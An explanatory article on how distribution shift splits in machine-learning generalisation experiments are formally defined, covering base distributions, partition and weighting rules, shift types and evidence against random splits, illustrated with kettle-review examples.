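# How distribution shift splits are formally defined in generalisation experiments

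## Data distributions, random splits and the need for deliberate ones

A generalisation experiment in machine learning measures how well a model handles data that differ from its training data. The experimenter splits the examples into a training set and a test set. Usually the split is random, so the two sets closely resemble each other. In a distribution shift split, the experimenter makes them differ deliberately. For example, the training set may contain short sentences and the test set long ones, or the training set may contain old newspaper articles and the test set recent ones. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, have run hundreds of generalisation experiments. Some have tried to define the splits formally, using basic probability theory, so that a reader can tell exactly which examples went into each set and why.

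### Inputs, outputs and the distributions behind them

A classifier might take the text of a product review as its input x and predict the review's label y, positive or negative. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of drawing a particular text together with a particular label. If ten reviews in every million consist of the words "it doesn't run", and eight of those ten are labelled negative, the joint probability of that text and a negative label is eight in a million.

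Any joint distribution factorises into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability of the text whatever its label, here ten in a million. The second, p(y | x), is the conditional probability of each label given the text, here 0.8 for negative. Multiplying them gives back eight in a million. The factorisation is useful because either part can change without the other. A rush of toy reviews at Christmas changes p(x), since people write about different things, but a given sentence may still express the same opinion. The conditional part changes when the same words start to carry a different label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which reviews 449 papers and sets out the GenBench taxonomy, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

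The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. If a shop accepts reviews only in English, Finnish reviews lie outside the support of its p(x). A 3,000-word English review of a teaspoon is unlikely but still lies inside it.

A data set is a sample from a distribution. The experimenter has 50,000 reviews on disk but cannot directly observe the distribution that produced them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term loosely. It applies "data distribution" to the arrangement of values in a data set, and a few lines later defines a probability distribution as a function that describes how likely each outcome is. The second meaning is the relevant one for splits. Almost every test review is new to the model in the sense that its exact text never occurred in training, but a new review from the training distribution is a much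 easier test than a review from a new distribution.

Most current language models also learn in more than one stage. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. In training, called finetuning when it follows pretraining, the model learns one task from a smaller set of examples, such as labelled reviews. At test time, the experimenter scores its predictions. Hupkes and colleagues give each stage its own joint distribution over inputs and outputs, so a review classifier built on a pretrained model involves three distributions. A classifier trained from scratch has no pretraining data, and a pretrained model given its task only through a prompt has no finetuning data.

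### What a random split measures

The simplest way to test the review classifier is to shuffle the 50,000 reviews, train on 40,000, keep 5,000 as a development set for adjusting settings, and test on the last 5,000. This is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) evaluation because each test review is drawn independently from the same distribution as the training reviews. In the notation above, p(x) and p(y | x) are the same in training and test.

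The resulting score has a precise meaning. If h is the model and ℓ is a loss that equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the experimenter observes the empirical error, an average over the n test examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Test error estimates the expected error, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], which is the average loss over the whole distribution. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three conditions for this estimate to be valid: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be i.i.d. draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. With 5,000 test reviews and an error of 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.4 percentage points; with 100 reviews it would be 3 points.

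A random split gives a good but narrow measure of performance, the model's average error rate on more data of the same kind. Even then, the average can hide large differences in accuracy. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, a standard model for Amazon reviews reached 71.9% accuracy on average but only 53.8% for the user at the tenth percentile.

Out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) evaluation draws the test data from a different distribution than the training data. The experimenter might train the classifier on reviews of electronics and test it on reviews of cosmetics. If accuracy falls from 92% on held-out electronics reviews to 80% on cosmetics reviews, the shift may not explain all twelve points, because cosmetics reviews may be harder to classify even for a model trained only on them. *WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the test distribution fixed and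 changing the training data where feasible. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs, with European fields for training and North American fields for testing. The model trained on the official training set scored 49.6% on the test photographs, while a model whose training set also included photographs from the test distribution scored 63.3%. This 13.7-point gap is much better evidence of an effect of the shift. Often the test domain has too few labelled examples for this comparison, so researchers instead compare against results on held-out training data or on a random split of all the data.

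For decades, according to Hupkes and colleagues, the only common requirement was that training and test data contain different examples, which a random split satisfied. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a suite of language understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. In the same period, studies repeatedly found that models with excellent i.i.d. scores failed when the genre changed, sentences grew longer, or familiar words appeared in new combinations.

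### The evidence against standard and random splits

Much of NLP used standard splits, fixed once and then shared by everyone, rather than random ones. In part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the well-known standard split divides the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank corpus into sections 00 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined how far the ranking of taggers depended on that split. They selected nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each with reported state-of-the-art results on it. Three would not compile or run properly. The other six reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, and the difference between every pair of taggers was statistically significant.

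Gorman and Bedrick then retrained the six taggers on twenty random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training and 10% each for development and testing, and applied a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated tests. Most of the ranking stayed the same, except for the position of the Stanford tagger, which had beaten the older LAPOS tagger by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. It was significantly better than LAPOS in only one of the twenty random splits and worse in two. On OntoNotes, a re-annotated version of much of the same text, it was never significantly better and was worse in fourteen. If a field publishes only improvements on a single test set, it will over the years select some systems that happen to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick therefore proposed comparing systems on many random splits.

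Gorman and Bedrick found slightly higher accuracy on random splits than on the standard one, although Hupkes and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that models do much worse on random splits. Gorman and Bedrick attribute the higher accuracy to documents being divided between the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and only once in the test set. When individual sentences are shuffled, the model trains on some sentences from such a document and is tested on the rest. The same would happen with the review classifier if twenty reviews of the same faulty kettle were split at random. Random splitting made the rankings less dependent on one draw, but it also made the test data more similar to the training data.

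In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested how that closeness affects estimates of performance on new data. For each of seven NLP tasks, they collected a new sample that any user would expect the model to handle, such as tweets from the day after the training tweets or headlines from a later year. They then checked which way of splitting the original corpus best predicted performance on the new sample. They compared random splits with length-based splits, which put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, and adversarial splits, which make training and test data approximately as different as possible.

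To compare scores across test sets, they used error reduction, r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b), where p_s is the system's performance and p_b is a simple baseline's performance. If a review classifier has 90% accuracy and guessing would get 50%, then r = 0.8, which means the classifier removes 80% of the baseline's error.

| Task | Random split | Length-based split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
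| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's encoding | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality estimation (error; lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
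| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples for all seven tasks. Length-based splits did so for five, even though every test sentence was longer than any training sentence, and adversarial splits did so for four. The mean squared difference from results on the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits.

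Those averages depend heavily on two tasks, word identification and swapped words, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the random splits' squared error. For both tasks, the new sample came from a different collection of books than the original. This is arguably already a change of domain, which would make the random splits' failure to predict the result unsurprising. Søgaard and colleagues count similar text sources as one domain. As a check on the tagging data, they report that a simple classifier could tell the Penn Treebank's development section from its test section with 64% accuracy, and from the new sample with 69%. On the other five tasks, the random splits erred in the same direction by smaller amounts.

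The choice of split could also reverse a ranking. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. They also trained three identical headline generators on similar amounts of text and tested them on headlines from 2004, scoring the overlap of word pairs with the real headline. The model trained on 1999–2003 scored 0.208 and one trained on a random half of 1994–2003 scored 0.205, but the model trained on 1994–1998 scored 0.161. Copying the input sentence scored 0.110. They traced part of the older model's lower score to a change in spelling, as newspapers had been replacing "U.S." with "US".

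Their advice was to collect several independent test sets, and to use biased splits where that is impossible. There is also a respectable case for conventional benchmarks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that in image recognition, model rankings carry over remarkably well between data sets, even to one built to be as unlike the original as possible, whereas accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar data sets. On this view, a conventional benchmark can pick the better model while misstating how good it is. But the same essay warns that rankings are less reliable for models trained on web text, because evaluators don't know how much material resembling the test each model has already seen.

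The question is still open. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their complaints into 22 recurring concerns, two of which are about splits. One is how the choice of split determines the kind of generalisation being tested, and the other is whether to sample typical inputs or look for failures. On the second, they conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation, a milder position than Søgaard took in 2020. They also examined the author checklists for the Association for Computational Linguistics and for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Both cover the details of the split, but not the reason for choosing a random or an adversarial one.

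### Different in what respect

Once an experimenter gives up random splits, the test data can differ from the training data in many ways, and the term "out-of-distribution" (o.o.d.) doesn't distinguish between them. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls a problem in-distribution when the process that generates the training examples is indistinguishable from the one that generates the test examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For the review classifier, o.o.d. data includes next year's reviews, reviews full of typing errors, reviews in Finnish and reviews of mascara, and success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn that researchers may believe they have made progress on o.o.d. data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four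 meanings of the term and propose a template for stating which shift a study covers.

A claim such as "the classifier generalises to longer reviews" therefore needs three details. The first is a definite property, such as length in words rather than in sentences. The second is a rule that assigns data by that property, for instance putting reviews of up to 200 words in training and longer ones in the test set. (Formal frameworks write this rule as a function that returns true or false for each value of the property.) The third is the stages between which the data differ. If the classifier started from a pretrained language model, that model was probably trained on many long reviews. The experiment can then show that finetuning on short reviews carries over to long ones, but not that the model can handle a length absent from all its training data.

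## The base distribution, the property of interest and the partition rule

Hupkes and colleagues define a split in general terms, expressing the base distribution, the property of interest and the partition rule in a few lines of probability theory. The definition is in the part of their paper on how training and test data come to differ. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

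### The definition

The definition starts from the base distribution, which describes all the data in an experiment:

p(x_base, y_base, τ)

As before, x and y are the input and output. The property of interest, τ (tau), is the feature along which the experimenter wants to test generalisation. For the review classifier, τ might be the number of words in the review. The experimenter again has only a sample from this distribution.

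A partition rule f takes a value of τ and returns true or false. In symbols, f: T → {true, false}, where T is the set of values that τ can take. For length in words, T is the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and a rule might return true for every number up to 200. Each stage has its own rule, and the data distribution at that stage is the base distribution conditioned on the rule being true:

p(x_ptr, y_ptr) = p(x_base, y_base | f_pretrain(τ) = true)

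p(x_tr, y_tr) = p(x_base, y_base | f_train(τ) = true)

p(x_tst, y_tst) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true)

The subscripts stand for pretraining, training and test. To condition on a rule, one discards every case for which the rule returns false and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1 again:

p_stage(x, y) = Σ p_base(x, y, τ) / P(f_stage(τ) = true)

The sum runs over the values of τ for which the rule returns true. τ appears only on the right-hand side because the model receives texts and labels but not the property.

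The base distribution needs τ as a separate variable because the text does not always determine it. The text determines a review's length, but two customers can write "love it" ten years apart, and a rule about dates must be able to put one of those reviews in the training set and the other in the test set.

For a model trained from scratch, only the training and test equations apply. If the model is pretrained, the base distribution must also cover the pretraining data. When the classifier is built on a pretrained language model, for example, a single base distribution must contain both stretches of web text paired with the next word and reviews paired with a sentiment.

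*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that predict how road users will move for self-driving cars, uses nearly the same definition. A characterisation function c maps each driving scenario to some representation, and a splitting function f maps that representation to SEEN (training and validation) or UNSEEN (test). In one of the benchmarks, c scores each scenario's relevance to safety, and f puts the top 15% in the test set. The output of c corresponds to τ. Navarro and colleagues stress that an experimenter can replace either function and keep the other, which is equally true of τ and f in Hupkes and colleagues' definition. But in *ControlledShifts*, f is a single function with two possible outputs, so every scenario ends up in exactly one set. Hupkes and colleagues use a separate rule for each stage, and their equations don't require the rules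 to assign each example to exactly one set.

### What can serve as the property

Hupkes and colleagues allow three kinds of property, including observable and unobservable ones. An observable property, such as sentence length, can be read from the example itself. Their example of an unobservable property is the time at which someone produced a text. Many collections record dates, so "unobservable" presumably means that the text alone doesn't reveal the property. If a shop has deleted the timestamps from its reviews, the rule "written before 2020" still picks out a definite set of reviews, but nobody can assemble it.

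The remaining kind of property depends on the model under study. Hupkes and colleagues suggest using how quickly the model learned an example, compared with its overall progress in training. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) measures learning speed by testing the model on the whole training set at every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. For each example, the researchers record the earliest step at which the model has answered correctly at ten checkpoints in a row. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a similar property to build two data sets from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Easy ImageNet" contains images that a standard network reliably learns early, and "Hard ImageNet" contains images that it learns late. Each has 500,000 training images and 50,000 test images.

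*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence that such a property belongs at least as much to the example as to a particular training run. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, each on ten different subsets of the data, and recorded the step at which each model learned to tell the preferred response from the rejected one in 300 test examples. The models learned the examples in a remarkably consistent order across all 40 runs. In the ImageNet experiments, however, the easy images lost their advantage when the researchers trained a network on one image at a time. The network learned easy images faster than hard ones only when it trained on enough easy images together. An image's difficulty therefore depends partly on the rest of the training data.

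A model-relative property also requires the experimenter to train a model before making the split, and the resulting split may be too hard to be informative. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* used a different measure of difficulty in its main experiments because models did so badly on the most difficult subset formed by learning speed.

### Ten sentences split by length

Suppose the base distribution consists of these ten short reviews of a kettle and gives each a probability of 0.1. (In a real experiment they would be only a sample from it.)

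| | Review | Length (τ) | Label (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Love it. | 2 | positive |
| 2 | Very good kettle. | 3 | positive |
| 3 | It doesn't run. | 3 | negative |
| 4 | Boils fast and looks great. | 5 | positive |
| 5 | Cheap but it works well. | 5 | positive |
| 6 | The lid broke after two days. | 6 | negative |
| 7 | I wanted to like it but it leaks everywhere. | 9 | negative |
| 8 | My old one lasted ten years and this lasted one. | 10 | negative |
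| 9 | Slow at first, but after a month I would not swap it. | 12 | positive |
| 10 | The shop sent the wrong colour twice and then refused to refund me. | 13 | negative |

Let f_train return true when τ is at most 6, and let f_test return true when τ is greater than 6. Reviews 1 to 6 satisfy the training rule, so f_train returns true with probability 0.6. Each of those six reviews has probability 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6 in the training distribution, and the other four have probability 0. In the test distribution, reviews 7 to 10 have probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 each.

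| | Base | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each short review | 1/10 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Probability of each long review | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mean length in words | 6.8 | 4 | 11 |
| Share of negative labels | 50% | 33% | 75% |

The rule splits the reviews only by length, but it also changes the balance of labels because the long reviews in this set are mostly complaints. A classifier that always answers "positive" would score 67% on the training distribution and 25% on the test distribution, a drop unrelated to its ability to read long reviews.

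In this example the two rules are opposites, but they need not be. If the training rule accepts lengths up to 5 and the test rule accepts lengths from 10 upwards, reviews 6 and 7 belong to neither set. An experimenter might want this gap so that no test review is only slightly longer than a training review. The rules can also overlap. If f_test returns true for every length, the model trains on short reviews and is tested on the whole base distribution.

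With overlapping rules, a short review has a non-zero probability in both distributions. The rules define only the distributions, so the experimenter must still draw separate examples for each data set, for instance by setting aside some of the short reviews at random before training.

A random split fits the same definition. Give each review a random number U between 0 and 1, drawn without regard to its text or label, and let τ be that number. The training rule returns true when U is at most 0.6, and the test rule returns true when it is greater. Since U is independent of x and y, conditioning on it changes nothing:

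p(x, y | U ≤ 0.6) = p(x, y) = p(x, y | U > 0.6)

The training and test distributions are both equal to the base distribution, which is the condition for i.i.d. evaluation.

The equality holds for the distributions but only approximately for the samples. There are 210 ways to choose six of the ten reviews for training. One of them is the length split, and 55, about a quarter, leave at most two negative reviews in the training set, as the length split does. With 50,000 reviews, chance differences this large almost never occur.

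Navarro and colleagues use a random split as a baseline for their three deliberate splits. On the random split, their models performed on average less than 1% worse on test data than on validation data. On the deliberate splits, the average error in a road user's predicted final position rose by 11%, 13% and 21%.

### Changing proportions with a weighting rule

Hupkes and colleagues do not discuss it, but the equations imply that a true/false rule can only remove some values of τ entirely, leaving the proportions among the others unchanged. Reviews 1 and 4 are equally likely in the base distribution, so they are equally likely in any training distribution that a rule on length produces, provided it contains both. No such rule can produce a training distribution with 90% short reviews and 10% long ones.

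*WILDS* treats the data in an experiment as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, and lets each domain's share differ between the training and test distributions. When the training and test images come from different hospitals, each hospital has a share of zero in one of the two distributions, and a partition rule can produce this split by excluding hospitals. In what *WILDS* calls subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the shares differ. One of its satellite image data sets combines the two settings, because the test images date from later years than the training images but the same regions occur in both.

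A weighting rule w covers these cases. It assigns each value of τ a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping an example with that value:

p_stage(x, y, τ) = w_stage(τ) p_base(x, y, τ) / E[w_stage(τ)]

The denominator is the average weight over the base distribution, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A partition rule is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

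Setting w to 1 for reviews of up to six words and 1/6 for longer ones gives a training distribution with 90% short reviews. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 2/3. Each short review then has probability 0.1 / (2/3) = 0.15, and the six together have 0.9. Each long review has probability 0.025, and the four together have 0.1.

According to *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026), Fisher introduced this construction, called a weighted distribution, in 1934 to model bias in how cases come to an observer's attention, and Rao gave it a unified theory in 1965. A common form is length-biased sampling, in which the weight is proportional to the size of the item. It can arise by accident, for example if someone samples the kettle reviews by picking random words and keeping the review that contains each one. The four long reviews then make up 65% of the sample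 instead of 40%, because they contain 44 of the 68 words.

*Size bias for one and all* (2013) notes that ordinary conditioning on an event amounts to weighting by 1 inside the event and 0 outside it, and that applying two weightings in either order is equivalent to weighting once by their product. Removing long reviews and then thinning out old ones therefore gives the same distribution as doing so in the reverse order.

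One can rewrite a weighting rule as a true/false rule by adding a random number to the property. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, models biased sampling by giving each object a selection probability φ and an independent random number U between 0 and 1, and including the object in the sample when U is at most φ. If τ is the pair of a review's length and its random number, then "U is at most w(length)" is a partition rule, and conditioning on it produces the weighted distribution. The limit therefore applies only to rules that use length alone. It is still clearer to write w separately, because the random number is not a property of interest in a generalisation experiment.

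The distinction between truncating and weighting matters because only weighting leaves a bias that the experimenter can undo. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, describe biased training data with a variable s that equals 1 for the examples the learner receives. The biased distribution is the true distribution conditioned on s = 1, which has the same form as the training equation above. To correct the bias, they multiply the cost of an error on each training example z by

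P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | z)

This is the overall probability of selection divided by the probability of selecting that example. For the 90/10 training distribution, it equals (2/3) / 1 = 2/3 for short reviews and (2/3) / (1/6) = 4 for long ones, which restores the original shares of 60% and 40%. In practice, the selection probabilities are estimated, and much of Cortes and colleagues' analysis concerns the effect of errors in these estimates.

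The correction works only if every example has some chance of selection, which both Cortes and colleagues and Tasche assume. Under the true/false length split, long reviews have no chance of entering the training set, so no weight can compensate for their absence. The test measures how well a model trained on the 90/10 distribution handles inputs that were rare in training, while a model trained on the truncated distribution has to extrapolate to lengths absent from its training data.

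### Why any two distributions fit

The definition is also so general that any two distributions satisfy it. This too is an inference from the equations and not a claim by Hupkes and colleagues. Take two distributions p₁ and p₂, however different. Let the base distribution be an equal mixture of them, and let τ record which of the two each example came from. If f_train returns true for origin 1, the training distribution is

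p(x, y | τ = 1) = ½ p₁(x, y) / ½ = p₁(x, y)

If f_test returns true for origin 2, the same calculation gives p₂ as the test distribution. The argument extends to pretraining if the mixture has a third component.

Hupkes and colleagues mention a study of how pretraining models on music affected their later learning of language. To fit this study into the definition, one can take a base distribution that is half music and half language, and let τ be whether an example is music or language. The mixture doesn't have to occur naturally.

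Tasche avoids this kind of artificial construction by describing the test distribution relative to the training distribution, which he calls more natural than bringing in another reference "without real-world meaning". But his approach requires that anything possible in the test distribution is also possible in the training distribution. The length split breaks that condition, since long reviews have probability 0 in training. An artificial base distribution makes it possible to describe such splits, which seems a good enough reason to use one.

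Sometimes the base distribution must include data that the experimenter has edited. In a benchmark about distractions, Navarro and colleagues hold out the 15% of driving scenarios with the most background road users, which are road users that don't affect what the car should do. They then delete these road users before testing. No rule on the original scenarios can produce this test set, because the edited scenarios don't occur among them. The split fits the definition only if the base distribution contains both versions of each scenario and τ records whether a scenario was edited as well as the count of background road users.

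Researchers can measure a shift by how much information an example from the mixture gives, on average, about which distribution it came from. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and, in an equal mixture, one bit if they have no examples in common. In practice, researchers can train a classifier to guess an example's origin, as Søgaard and colleagues did with their tagging data.

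*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports how well a classifier could tell the official test images from the training images in a collection of children's chest X-rays used to train pneumonia detection models. The classifier scored 0.697, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When the researchers shuffled the labels marking which set each image came from, the score fell to 0.503. For X-rays of healthy children alone it was 0.898, so the two sets differ much more for healthy children than for the collection as a whole. The researchers could not identify the cause, because the published data do not include enough information about how the images were acquired and selected. If τ is defined as "training file or test file", the split fits the equations, but it would still be hard to tell from a model's failure on the test images which change it had failed to handle.

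The definition therefore covers every possible shift and gives no reason to study one rather than another. This comes up when experiments are classified in the GenBench taxonomy. On its website, GenBench answers a reader who asks whether there is always a covariate shift, a change in p(x) alone, between pretraining and finetuning data. The answer is "There probably is", but recording it every time would hide the more interesting cases, in which the difference is deliberate. When models are pretrained by filling in hidden words, the pretraining texts contain special markers where the hidden words were, and the finetuning texts do not. GenBench leaves this difference out too, while conceding that it is, strictly speaking, a covariate shift.

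Researchers have to justify their choice of τ on other grounds. Navarro and colleagues chose properties that earlier work on driving had found relevant, so that their shifts would be "meaningful rather than arbitrary". For *WILDS*, researchers consulted experts in each field and looked for shifts that matter in real use. They also required each shift to cause a substantial drop in performance, which makes the benchmark demanding but unable to show how often shifts are harmless. For example, user, product category and date are equally valid choices of τ for Amazon reviews, but *WILDS* keeps the split by user and lists the other two among the shifts that caused no such drop.

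## What kind of shift a partition rule produces

The choice of τ also determines which part of the joint distribution changes. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the change can be in p(x) alone (covariate shift), in p(y | x) alone (concept shift), or in both (full shift).

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but not the risk for a person with given habits. For concept shift, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news. The articles may be the same everywhere, but which of them count as local depends on where the newspaper is. For full shift, Hupkes and colleagues give the example of adapting a multilingual model to a new pair of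 languages.

Under covariate shift, a single classifier can in principle be right on both the training and test data. When p(y | x) changes, the best label for the same text may differ between the two, and a classifier whose only input is the text can't give both labels.

### Conflicting names

In the GenBench taxonomy, Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y | x) alone "label shift". But in much of machine learning, "label shift" means a change in p(y), the overall share of each label, while p(x | y) stays the same. For the review classifier, complaints would become more common but customers would word them as before. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses "label shift" in this sense and calls a change in p(y | x) "concept drift".

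Storkey calls a change in p(y) "prior probability shift". Three years later, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) kept that name, added "concept shift" and tried to standardise the vocabulary. They found that the literature disagreed even on covariate shift, which one paper had defined as a change in p(y | x). Their closing summary mistakenly says that prior probability shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged, whereas their formal definition says p(x | y).

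| What changes | What stays the same | Hupkes and colleagues | Moreno-Torres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Labels given inputs | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| Labels given inputs | Inputs | Label shift | Concept shift |
| Overall share of each label | Inputs given labels | No separate name | Prior probability shift |
| Inputs, and labels given inputs | Neither | Full shift | No name |

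The table omits a causal condition. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only when the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, they use "prior probability shift" for a change in p(y), and "concept shift" means a change in p(x | y). By this definition, a review classifier could never undergo covariate shift, because a customer's opinion presumably causes the text of the review. Hupkes and colleagues drop the condition, which makes their categories easier to apply to text.

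Prior probability shift is usually a full shift in Hupkes and colleagues' terms. If complaints become more common, so do the phrases people use in them, which changes p(x). An ambiguous phrase also becomes more likely to be a complaint, which changes p(y | x). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* instead uses "semantic shift" or "concept shift" for any change in p(y | x), whether or not p(x) also changes.

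### What a rule does to each part

Bayes' rule shows which kind of shift a partition rule produces. Let A be the set of τ values for which the rule returns true. The probability that an example from the base distribution has text x, label y and a value of τ in A is

p(x) p(y | x) P(A | x, y)

Here P(A | x, y) is the share of examples with that text and that label that the rule keeps. Adding up over the labels gives p(x) P(A | x), and adding up over the texts as well gives P(A). Dividing one by another gives the two parts of the new distribution:

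p(x | A) = p(x) · P(A | x) / P(A)

p(y | x, A) = p(y | x) · P(A | x, y) / P(A | x)

In another chapter of the 2009 collection, Matthias Hein derives the same relations for a training set selected from a wider population. In the first equation, a text becomes more common if the rule keeps a larger share of its occurrences than of the data as a whole. In the second, a label becomes more common for a given text if the rule keeps a larger share of the text's occurrences with that label than of all its occurrences. So p(y | x) stays the same exactly when, for each text the rule keeps, the chance of keeping an occurrence doesn't depend on its label.

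Any rule based on a property that the text determines meets this condition. A rule on length keeps either all occurrences of "Love it." or none, whatever their labels. For a text that it keeps, P(A | x, y) and P(A | x) are both 1, so p(y | x) doesn't change. The length split of the ten kettle reviews is therefore a pure covariate shift, even though it also changes the balance of labels. The change in balance doesn't make it a prior probability shift, because p(x | y) changes too. "Love it." makes up a quarter of the positive training reviews and none of the positive test reviews.

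The condition also holds whenever each text has only one possible label. The text then determines the label, so P(A | x, y) equals P(A | x) and no rule can change p(y | x). Even a rule that puts every positive review in the training set and every negative one in the test set formally produces a covariate shift, though a classifier could learn nothing useful from the split. But we can't tell from the training data alone that a text has only one label. Hein points out that if selection removes every negative occurrence of a text, the remaining ones look unambiguous and we can learn nothing from them about the true p(y | x).

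If τ still carries information about the label once the text is known, p(y | x) can change. Suppose a company assigns each review at random to one of two annotators, one stricter than the other, and τ records who labelled it. A rule that keeps only the lenient annotator's work keeps about half the occurrences of every text, so p(x) stays the same. But if the lenient annotator always marks "OK for the price" as positive and the stricter one always marks it as negative, the rule keeps all its positive occurrences and none of its negative ones, which is a pure concept shift. Such cases are rare, because most properties that affect labels also affect what people write.

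For a weighting rule, the same equations hold with the average weight in place of the probability of being kept. Experimenters often use such a rule to balance a data set by discarding some examples of the more frequent label. Suppose they keep every negative review but only a quarter of the positive ones. A text that was negative 40% of the time in the base distribution is now negative 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 73% of the time, and one that was negative 10% of the time is now negative 31% of the time.

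The best answer for the first text changes from "positive" to "negative", while the best answer for the second stays "positive". Hein shows that, with two labels, a concept shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged as long as no text's probability of being positive crosses one half.

Hein's framework treats the training distribution as a selection from the test distribution, so, like Tasche's, it can't describe a length split. It also excludes two normal distributions with equal variance and different means, because the ratio of training density to test density grows without bound in one tail. Selecting both distributions from a common base, such as an equal mixture of the two, removes these restrictions.

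### One phrase with two labels

Take the phrase "it doesn't run" as a complete review, and let τ be the product category. Suppose that half of the phrase's occurrences are in software reviews and half in mascara reviews, and that the label is negative in 95% of the software cases and 5% of the mascara cases. In the base distribution, the phrase is negative with probability

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

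Of the phrase's negative occurrences, 95% are about software, so P(software | x, negative) = 0.95. A rule that keeps only software reviews gives

p(negative | x, software) = 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.95

The same calculation for mascara gives 0.05. If the classifier trains on software reviews and is tested on mascara reviews, a perfect learner answers "negative" and is wrong on 95% of the test cases with this phrase. This is a full shift, because mascara reviews also use different words in general.

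Hupkes and colleagues write that when training and test labels contradict each other, it is unclear which decision counts as good generalisation. A classifier that labels this phrase "negative" is right 95% of the time on software and 5% on mascara, and one that labels it "positive" has the opposite scores. Both average 50% over the two categories, and no classifier that sees only the phrase can do better. A low score on the mascara reviews would therefore be poor evidence of a failure to generalise, and a high score would suggest that the classifier had not learned its training data.

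According to Hupkes and colleagues, NLP researchers therefore tend to treat such a shift as an obstacle to remove. One remedy is to train the model further on the new domain, after which the experiment tests how well the model adapts. The other is to add a domain tag to the input, so the classifier receives "software: it doesn't run" or "mascara: it doesn't run". The tagged input determines τ, so the argument about length applies here too. Each tagged phrase has a fixed probability of being negative, 0.95 or 0.05, and the split becomes a pure covariate shift. A classifier that knows both categories can now be right 95% of the time on each.

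The tag doesn't supply the knowledge needed to interpret a review, though. If the training set contains only software reviews, the classifier never sees the mascara tag and must have learned elsewhere that mascara shouldn't run. If both tags occur in the same proportions in training and test, and nothing else differs, there is no shift. When the task changes, written instructions in a prompt serve the same purpose as the tag. An insulting sentence might be "negative" for sentiment and "positive" for toxicity, and the prompt specifies which task to perform.

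Adding τ to the input turns any split into a covariate shift, by the same argument. The type of shift therefore depends on both the data and what the experimenter includes in the model's input.

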